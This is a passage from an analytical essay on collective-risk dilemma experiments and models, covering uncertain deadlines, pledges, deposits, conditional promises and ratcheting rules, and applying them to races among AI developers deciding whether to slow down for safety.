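Groups gave more in the early rounds when the end was uncertain, and even more when it could come sooner. According to the study's preprint, groups whose game could end as early as round 8 gave close to the 15 units a round needed to reach the target by then. Groups whose game could end as early as round 6 gave less than the 20 units a round needed to be sure of reaching it in time. In both versions, the successful groups reached the target by about round 8.

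| | Ten rounds | End from round 8 | End from round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target | 8 of 12 | 9 of 14 | 7 of 15 |
| Members of successful groups who gave less than a fair share | 19% | 24% | 31% |
| Exactly a fair share | 44% | 31% | 19% |
| More than a fair share | 38% | 44% | 50% |

The success rate fell from 67% with a known deadline to 47% with the most uncertain one, but differences this large between the three versions would arise by chance about half the time.

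The last 15 groups also had unusually short games because of the dice. About six of them should have reached round 10, but only two did, a result with a probability of about 2%. The number of decisions recorded in the preprint implies that the eight groups that failed played just over seven rounds on average, while the seven that succeeded played nearly ten. Some of the failed groups might have reached 120 in games of a more typical length. The experiment therefore gives no sign that an uncertain end raises the success rate, but it doesn't establish that uncertainty lowers it.

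It also did not test a known deadline of six or eight rounds, because all three versions had the same average length. Groups whose game could end from round 8 paid much as if round 8 were the deadline, so simply announcing that deadline might have worked as well. A fixed deadline would have removed slow groups' chance of extra rounds.

The evidence that giving is less equal under an uncertain deadline is clearer. Ben's example suggests one cause, and differences in how fast members pay may be another. Members stop paying once the account holds 120 units, so if some rush, those who planned to pay steadily may never need to finish. With ten certain rounds, members have less reason to rush, so slower members have longer to catch up.

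Participants also responded to one another more when the end was uncertain. They could see what each member had given in the previous round, but not the group's running total. In successful groups with an uncertain end, people tended to give more after the others had given more, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.27. The preprint reports no significant correlation in the ten-round groups or in the groups that failed.

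Fernández Domingos and colleagues consider this reciprocity important for success. But part of the correlation could be due to timing. If everyone gives heavily at first and less later, each member's giving will rise and fall with the group's even if nobody is reacting to anyone else. The link remains in a regression in the preprint that controls for the half of the game and the money already given, so timing is probably not the whole explanation. Still, the correlations account for only about 8% of the variation in what people gave, and the experiment didn't vary reciprocity to test whether more reciprocal groups succeed more often.

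### A model with five strategies

To explain the change in behaviour, Fernández Domingos and colleagues simulated a population of 50 players who copy those who earn more. Each player follows one of five strategies and stops giving once the group reaches the target.

| Strategy | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always-0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always-4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reciprocal | 2 | 4 if the other five gave at least 10 in the last round, otherwise 0 |
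| Compensator | 2 | 0 if the other five gave more than 10 in the last round, otherwise 4 |

With ten certain rounds, always-2 is stable. A lone always-0 player makes the group miss the target by 20 units and can expect to keep 4 units instead of 20. Always-2 is no longer stable when the game can end at any point from round 6. Five always-2 players and one always-0 player still reach 120 if the game lasts until round 12, which happens 26% of the time. The always-0 player keeps all 40 units in those games and averages 13.4 across all games, more than the average of 9.7 that each member earns when all six give 2 a round.

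Reciprocal players do better. Six of them together give 12 units in the first round and 24 in each later round, so they pass 120 in round 6, the earliest round in which the game can end. A reciprocal player who meets only always-0 players gives 2 units once and then stops, so they lose little by trying to cooperate.

Compensators can exploit reciprocal players. One compensator among five reciprocal players gives only 6 units in total, while each of the others gives 26. Always-0 players can exploit compensators. The population therefore cycles from always-0 players to reciprocal players to compensators and back, and reciprocal players become more common than under a known deadline.

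The model predicts the direction of these changes correctly, but it fits the data less well than it appears to. Its success rate hardly changes with uncertainty. The preprint's method counts any population of always-2 players as certain to succeed, although such players reach 120 less than half the time when the end is uncertain. If the published results use the same rule, they overstate success under uncertainty.

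Inequality is a bigger problem for the model. In the main calculation, each population settles on a single strategy before a new one appears, so all six members of a group give the same amount. The "polarization" there is a difference between populations at different times, while the Brussels experiment measured differences between people in the same group. When strategies can mix in the preprint's model, its results closely match the ten-round groups, but it predicts more inequality under uncertainty than there was in the experiment.

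### When a loss can strike in any round

In the Brussels game, a loss could occur only once, after the last round. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, by Abou Chakra and colleagues (2018), models losses that can occur earlier or more than once. Players, usually in pairs, contribute over up to four rounds. A loss takes a set fraction of their remaining money and becomes less likely as their total contributions grow. Contributions protect against later losses but can't restore money already lost.

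A simplified example shows why the risk of an early loss favours early giving. Two players have €40 each and need to collect €40 between them. In each of two rounds, they have a 90% chance of losing 60% of their money unless they have reached the target. If both pay €20 at once, they keep €20 each. If both wait until round 2, they will probably suffer the loss first and have €16 each, too little to reach the target. If the loss could come only at the end of round 2, waiting would cost them nothing.

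Abou Chakra and colleagues compared four timings and several ways in which contributions might reduce the risk.

| When a loss can occur | When simulated players gave |
|---|---|
| In every round | Mostly in the first round |
| Only in the first round | In the first round, then nothing |
| Only in the last round, and the risk drops sharply near a threshold | Late |
| Only in the last round, and the risk falls gradually | About equally in each round |
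| In one round picked at random | Earlier than when the loss comes last |

Waiting to give did best only when players knew the deadline and could remove nearly all the danger by crossing a threshold. Early giving also did best in games between a rich player and one with a quarter of the wealth, unless the loss could come only at the end.

Players gave little or nothing when the loss was small, and they also held back when lowering the risk took so much money that little would be left to protect. Suppose the risk falls in a straight line from 100% when nobody has given anything to zero when both players have given everything. In a single round, the first small contribution pays for itself only if a loss would take more than two thirds of a player's money. With four rounds and a possible loss in each, money given in round 1 lowers the risk four times, so the threshold falls to one third.

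Abou Chakra and colleagues conclude that cooperation doesn't require a catastrophe. No single loss has to be catastrophic, but four successive losses of one third would leave a player with less than a fifth of the original sum.

Some of the comparisons are unfair because the games differ in total risk. A 50% risk in a single round becomes a 94% chance of at least one loss when it is repeated over four rounds. Players who face repeated losses may give more simply because they are in more danger. It is fairer to compare a loss in the last round with a loss in a random round, since both games have only one possible loss. Players gave similar amounts in these two games but gave earlier when the round was random. Abou Chakra and colleagues describe the two cases as qualitatively similar, so the effect of uncertainty alone looks more modest than the paper's title suggests.

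Most of the results come from pairs, where each player supplies a large part of the protection. Groups of eight gave less in a single round, although repeated losses offset much of this effect.

The simulations show which timing earns more, but not that people will choose it. The Brussels participants did contribute earlier, but those whose game could end after round 6 didn't do so early enough to be safe.

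### Uncertain targets and uncertain risks

A group can deal with an uncertain deadline by paying the same money sooner, as long as it knows the earliest possible date and has time to act. Paying sooner doesn't solve the problem of an uncertain target, because guarding against a higher target takes more money. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies, including Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), which found that uncertainty about the required amount makes people less willing to contribute. The simulations with uncertain targets described earlier gave similar results.

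The payoffs of the 2008 game help to explain why. When the target is known, the last €2 decides whether the group succeeds, so it is well worth paying. If the target is instead equally likely to be any even amount from €92 to €148, a group that has collected €106 has a 28% chance of success, and another €2 raises it only to 31%. A member who has given €18 can expect to keep €7.66 by stopping and €7.59 by paying another €2. All six would be much better off if they collected €148 and kept about €15 each for certain, but nobody gains by being the only one to pay another €2.

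If members can't find out the true risk and care only about expected earnings, a risk that is equally likely to be 10% or 90% has the same effect as a known risk of 50%, because expected earnings depend on the average risk. Uncertainty about the risk starts to matter when somebody can learn the true figure before deciding. If all six members learned it and made the choice that paid them best as a group, they would reach the target at 90% and give nothing at 10%. Their average earnings would rise from €20 to €28, but half the time they would leave the 10% risk in place.

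In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) study groups of six that need three contributors. The risk in each game is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%. Some players always contribute and some never do. Others, called adaptive agents, pay a fee to observe the risk and contribute only if it is at or above a level they have set for themselves.

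Adding these adaptive agents raised both cooperation and group success when the fee was low and the agents were willing to contribute at low risks, for instance from 20% upward. When they contributed only at risks of at least 60% or 80%, groups did worse than without them. A contribution in this model costs a tenth of a player's endowment, so one that decides the outcome is worth making whenever the risk is above 10%. An agent that contributes only at risks of 60% or more will therefore often withhold a contribution that would have saved the whole group.

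The study compares populations with and without adaptive agents, so it doesn't show whether cooperation would be higher under a known risk. Players also decide only once, with no deadline and no chance to wait. In this setup, selection doesn't reliably favor the adaptive agents that help groups most. Adaptive agents spread most easily when they contributed only at risks above about 50%, but groups succeeded more often when the agents also contributed at much lower risks.

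## Do promises made in advance change what members contribute?

Anna plans to start contributing in round 6, and Ben never contributes. The other members can't tell the two apart before then. Anna could tell them in advance what she will give, but Ben could make the same promise, so the others would have to decide whom to believe.

Promises differ in when they take effect and what happens if a member breaks them. A non-binding pledge states what a member intends to give, with no penalty for breaking it. Under pledge and review, the other members also judge the pledge, or how well the member has kept it. A member can back a promise with money, by paying a deposit or accepting a penalty for breaking it. A conditional promise takes effect only if enough others make it too.

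### Pledges in the collective-risk game

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested non-binding pledges with 240 students in Magdeburg. It used the 2008 game at 50% risk, but a computer chose everyone's contributions in the first three rounds. In equal groups, each member contributed €2 a round. In unequal groups, three "poor" members contributed €4 a round and three "rich" members contributed nothing, so the rich entered round 4 with €40 and the poor with €28. Every group's account held €36 at the start of that round.

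Half of the groups could make pledges. After round 3 and again after round 7, their members announced how much they meant to give in the rest of the game.

| Groups | Reached €120 without pledges | Reached €120 with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tavoni and colleagues conclude that communication increases success dramatically. Across equal and unequal groups together, success rose from 7 of 20 groups without communication to 13 of 20 with it. But there were too few groups to be sure that communication made the difference, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in nine.

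Pledges have a good chance of working in this game because members want to pay if they expect the others to pay. In an equal group, a member who has €34 at the start of round 4 can expect to keep €20 if everyone gives €2 a round, but only €17 if everyone stops giving. A believable pledge therefore only has to show members whether the others will keep giving.

Unequal groups also have to agree on how much each member gives. If all six members give €2 a round from round 4, the poor end up with €14 each, the same as they could expect if everyone stopped giving. The rich end up with €26 each, compared with an expected €20 if everyone stopped. Both groups do better than if everyone stopped when the rich give somewhat more than the poor. For example, if each rich member gives €18 and each poor member gives €10, the rich keep €22 each and the poor keep €18.

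In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor members each gave about €20 over the whole game, counting the computer's rounds. This left the rich no better off on average than if everyone had stopped contributing. In the groups that failed, the rich gave €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Rich members' contributions already differed in round 4, averaging €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that went on to fail.

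Groups mostly kept their pledges. In their second pledges, equal groups promised €29.60 on average for the last three rounds, and they gave €30. Unequal groups promised €32.60 and gave €31.80. Members who gave less than they pledged were more likely to be in a failed group, but this doesn't show that broken pledges caused the failures, because once the target is out of reach, a member does best to stop giving, even if they pledged more.

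Two later studies in which groups could make non-binding agreements, however, did not find that the agreements raised contributions. One of them used a game with a target. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) review both studies in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*.

Half of the equal groups without pledges succeeded, compared with one in ten groups at the same risk in 2008. In 2008, members at 50% risk gained nothing on average by paying their fair share. In the later experiment, members who had made the three compulsory payments owed only €14 of their remaining €34, so paying the rest was worthwhile. A compulsory first instalment may therefore help a group as much as a pledge does, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different students.

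### When members grade one another's pledges

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own climate target and then submits these targets to review. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested a simple form of this process with 195 students in groups of five.

Each student had five black chips worth €0.10 and 15 red chips worth €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the five group members. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the chance of this loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100 chips.

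Above 50 chips, each additional red chip contributed is therefore worth €0.45 to each member and €2.25 to the group, but it costs its owner €1. A member who cares only about money will keep their red chips even if everyone else gives theirs. This makes the game a harder test for pledges than the Magdeburg game, where members had a financial reason to contribute once they expected the others to do so.

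The students chose a group target, made individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four conditions, members also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as in German schools, and everyone saw the average grades. Depending on the condition, they gave the grades after the pledges, between the two contributions, or at the end.

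Grading raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. Groups set significantly higher targets when the grading came after the pledges or at the end, and pledges were somewhat higher in all three conditions with grading. Contributions rose most, by 19%, when members knew they would be graded at the end, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 11% of the time. With the other two timings, contributions did not differ significantly from those in groups without grading.

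Barrett and Dannenberg call the effect on contributions relatively small, but a 19% increase, if real, matters a good deal within the game. It raises the average group's total from about 58 chips to 69 and cuts the chance of the loss from 84% to 62%, which is worth €4.40 to each member. The experiment couldn't establish whether an effect of this size was real, because each condition had only about ten groups and totals varied widely, from 25 to 95 chips among groups with grading at the end.

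Any benefit seems to have come through members' expectations of one another. Groups with higher targets pledged more, members who saw high pledges expected more of one another, and those who expected more gave more. After accounting for these links, Barrett and Dannenberg found no direct effect of review on contributions. Groups with low pledges tended to give little, and many groups with high pledges also gave little.

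Grading can also give members a reason to pledge less. When grading came at the end, members who had pledged more got worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount, by about 1.6 points for ten extra chips pledged. The students didn't pledge less in response, but they played only once after three practice rounds, so they had little chance to learn that higher pledges went with worse grades.

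### Putting money behind a promise

Del Ponte and colleagues let people make promises repeatedly and fined some of them for breaking their promises. Their 371 participants in Singapore played in groups of three. In every round, each member chose how much to produce, up to 40 units. Producing more earned more money but raised the risk that a disaster would wipe out a member's earnings for that round. Members who considered only their own earnings would produce 25.8 units each, while the group would do best at 19.2.

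After three ordinary rounds, some groups began making agreements. Members proposed limits on their own production for the next three rounds, voted on the full set of limits, and then each decided whether to join. In some of these groups, a member who joined and then exceeded their limit paid a fine for every extra unit. Del Ponte and colleagues set the fine high enough to hold members to 19.2 units if everybody had joined and promised that much.

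| | No agreements | Pledges | Pledges with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average production | 23.5 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| Average limit that members promised | | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Members who joined | | 85% | 80% |
| Promises that members kept | | 90% | 98% |

The fines made people more likely to keep their promises, but the average promise allowed more production than groups without agreements produced. Most members had therefore promised nothing that required them to change. In other versions of the experiment, members also rated one another and the best-rated member had a tree planted in their name, but this didn't reduce production either.

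A fine for breaking a promise works only if members can't avoid it by promising little or staying out. A deposit tied to a fixed contribution prevents small promises, but it doesn't stop members from staying out. Suppose each member of the 2008 group first pays a separate deposit, which the lottery can't touch and which they get back only if they give at least €20. If nobody else contributes at 90% risk, giving €20 costs a member €2 on average. Getting back a deposit of just over €2 outweighs that loss, so "nobody gives" is no longer stable.

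If the others would cover the gap, however, a member saves €20 by giving nothing, so only a deposit above €20 would make contributing the better choice. A smaller deposit could get a group to start contributing but would leave free-riding profitable. Deposits of either size have an advantage over the losses for missed intermediate targets, because only the member who held back loses money.

Del Ponte and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Cherry and McEvoy in which members who broke an agreement lost their deposits. Contributions rose significantly when the agreement took effect only if everyone joined. Someone still has to get members to pay the deposit.

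### Requiring contributions to rise

Another remedy for low promises is a rule that members can't do less than before. Under the Paris Agreement, each new national pledge should go beyond the last. Gallier and Sturm tested a similar rule with 340 students in groups of four, who could each contribute up to 100 units in each of five periods. Members who considered only their own earnings would give 15 units a period, but the group would do best if everyone gave 90. The table shows contributions on a scale where 15 units is 0% and 90 units is 100%.

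| Rule | First period | Last period | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 29% | 40% |
| At least as much as last time | 11% | 32% | 22% |
| More than last time | 10% | 30% | 20% |

The rules made contributions rise, but they started so low that groups with a rule gave far less overall than groups without one. Contributions in groups without a rule declined steadily, and by the end both kinds of group were contributing about the same amount.

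The payoffs explain why members started low. Giving *g* units instead of 15 lowers a member's payoff for that period by 0.02(*g* − 15)², whatever the others do. Suppose Clara gives 50 in the first period to see whether the others will respond. She loses 24.5 units. If nobody responds, she can go back to 15 and lose nothing more, unless a rule forbids members to give less than before. Under that rule, she has to give at least 50 in all five periods and loses at least 122.5 units in total.

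To risk no more than 24.5 in total under the rule, Clara would have to start at about 31 instead of 50. The students were a little more cautious than that, giving an average of about 23 units in the first period with either rule, compared with 52 without one.

Under this rule, Clara also loses the leverage that small payments give in Schelling's scheme. Once she has given 50, the others know that she can't stop, so they don't have to give anything to keep her going. The students played the five-period game five times, and under the stricter rule their cooperation fell from 35% in the first game to 10% in the last.

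Gallier and Sturm cite two other experiments, by Dorsey in 1992 and Kurzban and colleagues in 2001, in which members contributed more when they could raise their pledges but not lower them. Members in those games could revise their pledges continuously during a period and paid only the final amount. A pledge of 50 obliged a member to pay 50 once instead of in every later period. Members could also raise a pledge a little at a time while watching what the others did.

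Members may also cooperate more if they can commit more often. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, gave 368 students in Cologne 100 units each per round for five rounds. The students again formed groups of four, and each unit contributed paid every member half a unit. Some students made one decision a round, and others divided the same 100 units over five decisions. These commitments were irreversible payments, so the experiment tested small steps instead of promises.

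| Average contribution per round | One decision a round | Five decisions a round |
|---|---|---|
| Free to give less than in the last round | 31.5 | 59.5 |
| Not allowed to give less than in the last round | 28.7 | 58.4 |

More frequent decisions nearly doubled contributions, with or without the rule. The rule made no significant difference overall. With one decision per round, the rule cut first-round contributions from 46.4 to 20.9 but raised last-round contributions from 11.1 to 35.6.

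Gallier and colleagues attribute the success of small steps to how people react to being exploited. When students made one decision a round, those who had given more than the rest of their group cut their next contribution by an average of 17.2 units, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. Any gap between members therefore tends to lower contributions. With five decisions a round, members' first contributions averaged 17.7 units instead of 46.4, and the gaps stayed much smaller.

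That result is the best laboratory support so far for Schelling's idea that people can test each other's good faith while risking little. But people may give more simply because they are asked more often. Someone who feels that each request deserves a little will give more when asked five times. A version with five decisions but no information about others' contributions would separate the two explanations. The game also had no target, and most collective-risk experiments already allow ten decisions, so the result doesn't show what effect more rounds would have in those experiments.

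### Paying to arrange an agreement

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters supplied the agreement at no cost to the players. In practice, somebody has to find partners, settle the terms and check that everyone keeps to them. Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues include this cost in a series of evolutionary models, beginning with *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013). Before two players play a one-off game, one can propose an agreement to cooperate, and the proposer pays to arrange it. A partner who accepts and then defects must pay the proposer compensation. If the partner refuses, the two don't play.

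Suppose helping costs a player €10 and is worth €30 to the partner, so two players who help each other gain €20 each. Arranging an agreement costs the proposer €4. A partner who accepts and then defects gains €30 minus the compensation, which is less than the €20 from cooperating if the compensation is above €10. The compensation has to be at least €14 to protect the proposer from any loss, because it must cover both the wasted help and the cost of the agreement.

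High compensation doesn't stop people from leaving others to arrange agreements. Some players may keep every agreement they are offered but never propose one. When such a player meets a proposer, the player earns €20 and the proposer earns only €16. Two players who never propose don't reach an agreement and earn nothing, while two proposers can split the cost of arranging one and earn €18 each. Both types earn the same on average when eight ninths of the population are proposers, and then only about one meeting in 80 ends without an agreement.

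If arranging an agreement costs €12 instead of €4, the proposers' share falls to four sevenths, and nearly one meeting in five ends without an agreement. At €20 or more, arranging an agreement costs the proposer at least as much as cooperation would bring. Han and colleagues likewise find that agreements support cooperation when the cost of arranging them is low enough and the compensation is high enough.

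Han, Pereira and Lenaerts extend the idea to larger groups in *Evolution of commitment and level of participation in public goods games* (2017). In their model, players who propose an agreement go ahead only if enough members accept it. Proposers should require more members to sign when the dilemma is harder and when the agreement takes more resources to arrange. Related models deal with races to develop AI.

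Proposers in the two-player model have an advantage because they can walk away from anyone who refuses. Members of a collective-risk group can't escape their shared danger this way, and if the others reach the target, someone who refused to sign is just as safe as they are.

### Promises that depend on enough others

A conditional promise can solve this problem when a group has only two members. Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, gave each player 12 units. Each player kept what they didn't contribute and received three quarters of the pair's total contributions. If Anna gives all 12 units and Ben gives nothing, she ends up with 9 and he has 21. In some versions, the players first made pledges, which took effect only if both accepted them. In the simplest of these, each player kept their 12 units if either refused.

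Anna can then pledge all 12 units without risk, because she can refuse if Ben's pledge is too low. She also has a strong bargaining position, because if he pledges 6 and she refuses, she loses only 1.5 units while he loses 7.5.

The vote raised the pairs' combined earnings in every version of the experiment, and in the simplest version the improvement lasted through all 20 repetitions. Lippert and Tremewan had expected players who cared only about money to pledge no more than 2 units in that version. They suggest that the vote helped because conditional cooperators could test their partners before committing.

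A larger group often doesn't need every member to contribute, and this changes the incentives. Suppose five members have €40 each and a 90% risk of losing whatever they keep. The risk disappears if at least four of them pay €20 each. Each member can sign a promise to pay that takes effect only once four have signed. The table compares the expected payoffs from this conditional promise and an unconditional one.

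| Others who sign | Sign the conditional promise | Promise unconditionally and pay | Don't sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one or two | €4 | €2 | €4 |
| Three | €20 | €20 | €4 |
| All four | €20 | €20 | €40 |

As in Admati and Perry's subscription game, signing is safe even if too few others sign, because the promise then lapses. A member who had promised unconditionally would in that case pay €20 for nothing. If exactly three others sign, a member who also signs raises their own expected payoff from €4 to €20.

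If exactly four members sign, they also have good reason to keep their promise even without a penalty for breaking it. Each knows that if they don't pay, the group fails and their own expected payoff falls to €4 at most.

The bottom row of the table shows why Ben might not sign. If he expects the other four to sign, he can stay out and keep €40 instead of €20. But every member would prefer to be the one who stays out. If signing stays open until a deadline, each may wait for the others to sign first, and the group may reach the deadline with only three signatures.

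How often this happens depends on what members expect of one another. A member who signs gains €16 if exactly three others sign and loses €20 if all four do. If members decide independently and all have the same chance of signing, the expected gain and loss balance when that chance is about 76%. The group then gets at least four signatures only about two thirds of the time, even though signing could never leave anyone worse off than if the group failed.

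The members could instead require all five signatures and pay €16 each. Nobody could then gain by staying out, since refusing would cut a member's expected payoff from €24 to €4. But the agreement would fail if even one member refused out of stubbornness or by mistake. If each member has a 10% chance of refusing for such reasons, all five sign only 59% of the time, while at least four sign 92% of the time.

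Members can also set their own conditions. Lippert and Tremewan describe a scheme by Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) in which each person promises to contribute if at least a certain number of people do. Four members could use it to put pressure on Ben by promising to pay only if all five do. But Ben may not believe them. Once he refuses, the four would do better to sign a new agreement without him and keep €20 each than to accept an expected €4. He can count on a new agreement as long as they have time to draw one up before the deadline. If he refuses at the last moment, they can't, and his refusal costs him €20 on average.

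## How far AI development resembles a collective-risk dilemma

In the collective-risk game, a member who stays out of an agreement keeps more money and is as safe as those who paid. A company that stays out of an agreement to slow AI development might also be the first to build a very valuable system.

Powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if developers build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. In the game's terms, the members are the companies or states that develop AI. They contribute by slowing down or doing safety work, and the target is enough restraint to keep the danger low. If they fall short, all of them lose, and so do billions of people who had no say. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took these wider losses into account.

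### Where the comparison is weak

The account in the 2008 game could only grow. Safety research is similar, because what researchers learn today can also make later systems safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a year of safety research at the normal pace cuts the danger from every later system by almost two thirds. But a paused developer can resume at any time, and then only what people learned or put in place during the pause remains.

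In the game, every member's money counted equally, so five members could make up for a sixth who gave too little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced developer, so restraint by the others doesn't reduce it if the leader races.

How much a single holdout matters therefore depends on how far behind it is. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a joint pause, which cuts it to 27%. The figures are illustrative, and Gan assumes that the first developer to finish ends the danger for everyone. If the second developer carries on regardless, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79% instead of 7%.

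Nobody knows how much restraint is enough or when AI will become dangerous, and the date depends on how fast developers work. Suppose it would take six more years at today's speed. If developers double their speed, safety researchers have only three. Members of the 2008 groups could wait until round 6 to start paying and still pay their full share, but a developer that races now and postpones caution leaves less time for it.

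### An example with five developers

A prize for finishing first can reverse the incentive to slow down. In an invented example, five developers each have a business worth $100 billion, and slowing down costs a developer $20 billion. If at least four slow down, there is no catastrophe. Otherwise, there is a 40% chance of one that leaves all five with nothing.

A developer's choice is decisive if exactly three of the others slow down. It keeps $80 billion for certain if it slows down too, but if it races it has a 60% chance of keeping $100 billion, which is worth $60 billion on average. It therefore prefers to slow down, and would at any risk above 20%, the share of its business it gives up by doing so. The same rule determined the most that a member of the 2008 game had reason to contribute.

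A prize for finishing first can make racing worth more to the decisive developer than slowing down. The fifth developer races regardless, so it wins the prize if the decisive developer slows down. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning. Racing is then worth 60% of the sum of $100 billion and half the prize. That exceeds the $80 billion from slowing down once the prize is above about $67 billion.

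The next table repeats the calculation for other risks. The last column assumes that all five must slow down and that they then have equal chances of winning.

| Risk if too few slow down | Prize that makes racing better, four needed | Prize that makes racing better, all five needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Any | Any |
| 40% | $67 billion | $50 billion |
| 60% | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 90% | $1,400 billion | No prize is large enough |

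If the risk of disaster from racing is 90%, a developer that joins four others in slowing down still has a one in five chance of winning the prize, while a developer that races has only a one in ten chance of surviving to collect it.

The prize also makes holding out more attractive. If the other four slow down, the fifth gains $20 billion by racing when there is no prize and about $73 billion when the prize is $67 billion.

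If all five developers shared the prize equally whoever won, a larger prize would instead give the decisive developer more reason to slow down, because a catastrophe would destroy its share too. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "Windfall Clause", under which developers would promise society a large part of any such gain. The clause would also help if it left the winner with less than $67 billion.

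### Whether the prize outweighs the danger

People who see AI as a shared danger tend to think the prize is smaller, or the risk larger, than those racing to build it believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take this view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They argue that racing makes a catastrophe more likely, partly by undermining safety research, and that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest.

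Even when the prize is small, a developer has reason to hold back only if it expects enough others to do so. If only two of the other four developers in the example slow down, a third doing so can't prevent the danger. Racing is then worth $60 billion on average even without a prize, while slowing down is worth $48 billion.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes these remarks as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. The remarks are weak evidence, though, because a company head gives up nothing by supporting a pause that nobody expects.

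On the other view, AI is a contest, and a developer that slows down mainly helps its rivals, though the leader may still prefer a moratorium. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), suppose that the loser gets nothing, that racing brings a 20% chance of catastrophe if the leader wins, and that the rival would respect a moratorium. A leader with a 50% chance of winning under the moratorium could raise that chance to 73% by racing. It prefers the moratorium only if it would lose the prize in a catastrophe and also suffer further harm equal to at least 58% of the prize's value. A more secure leader has less to gain from racing. If its chance under the moratorium is 70%, the risk of losing the prize in a catastrophe is enough to deter it, even without further harm.

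### Short and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a contest between two teams to complete a number of rounds. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions, which takes money and time, or skip them and move faster. The teams share a small income in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that skips precautions risks a setback that wipes out its earnings.

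Some teams always act safely, some never do, and conditional teams act safely in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. More successful strategies spread through a population, as in the evolutionary models described earlier.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose skipping safety precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of a setback. If the prize is worth 100 and a safe team takes a year to finish, the model gives these expected winnings per year.

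| | Rival is safe | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 0 |
| Team that cuts corners | 60 | 30 |

Each team does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both were safe. At this speed, the conflict exists at risks from 33% to 78%. Teams cut corners at lower risks and earn more by doing so, while safe strategies prevail at higher risks. With five teams, the conflict extends to a risk of 94%, because the chance that at least one team will cut corners and win is higher.

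The lower boundary depends on how Han and colleagues measure success. They count winnings per unit of time, so winning the same prize in a third less time raises a team's score by half. If the prize were worth the same whenever a team won it, two safe teams would earn more on average than two reckless ones at any level of risk. The measure also covers only the teams' earnings, so a risk that looks worth taking in the model may not be acceptable to the public.

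In a long race, the prize is so distant that the income from each round matters more. With the model's standard costs and no chance of detection, two safe teams earn more than two reckless ones when the risk is above 50%, but conditional teams tend to displace reckless ones from 25%. Between those values, teams are more careful than their own earnings justify, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risks.

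Much of the difference comes from how much time teams have to respond. A conditional team that meets a reckless one loses a single round before it responds. That lost round matters little in a long race, but in a short one it means the team loses the prize.

The advice to encourage risk-taking doesn't apply to a shared disaster. When Han and colleagues let a disaster hit both teams equally, conditional teams have an advantage over reckless ones only at risks above 50%, because being careful no longer protects them from a reckless rival. The range in which teams were too careful disappears. In short races, sharing the loss makes little difference, because a safe team that is about to lose the prize would lose little more in a disaster.

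### Agreements that developers can refuse

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models competition among five strategies and adds a stage in which the two teams can agree to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A team that then cuts corners can lose speed as a punishment, but punishing it can slow the other team too.

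| Strategy | Accepts the agreement | Behaviour in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Yes | Safe if the rival also accepts, otherwise cuts corners |
| Punisher | Yes | Same as a signer, but punishes a rival that breaks the agreement |
| Cheat | Yes | Cuts corners anyway |
| Open risk-taker | No | Cuts corners |
| Independent safe team | No | Always safe |

Open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, punishers when it is intermediate, and independent safe teams when it is high. The payoffs of the short race suggest why. If one team refuses the agreement at 60% risk, both teams cut corners and each gets 30 instead of 50. At 20% risk, two teams that cut corners can each expect 60, so they do better without an agreement.

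If teams can't make agreements, punishing everyone who cuts corners can suppress risk-taking even at low risk, where the teams would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and it happens when punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher. When punishment harms the punisher too much, many teams still cut corners at intermediate risk. Voluntary agreements reduce both problems, and they don't require a regulator to know the true risk.

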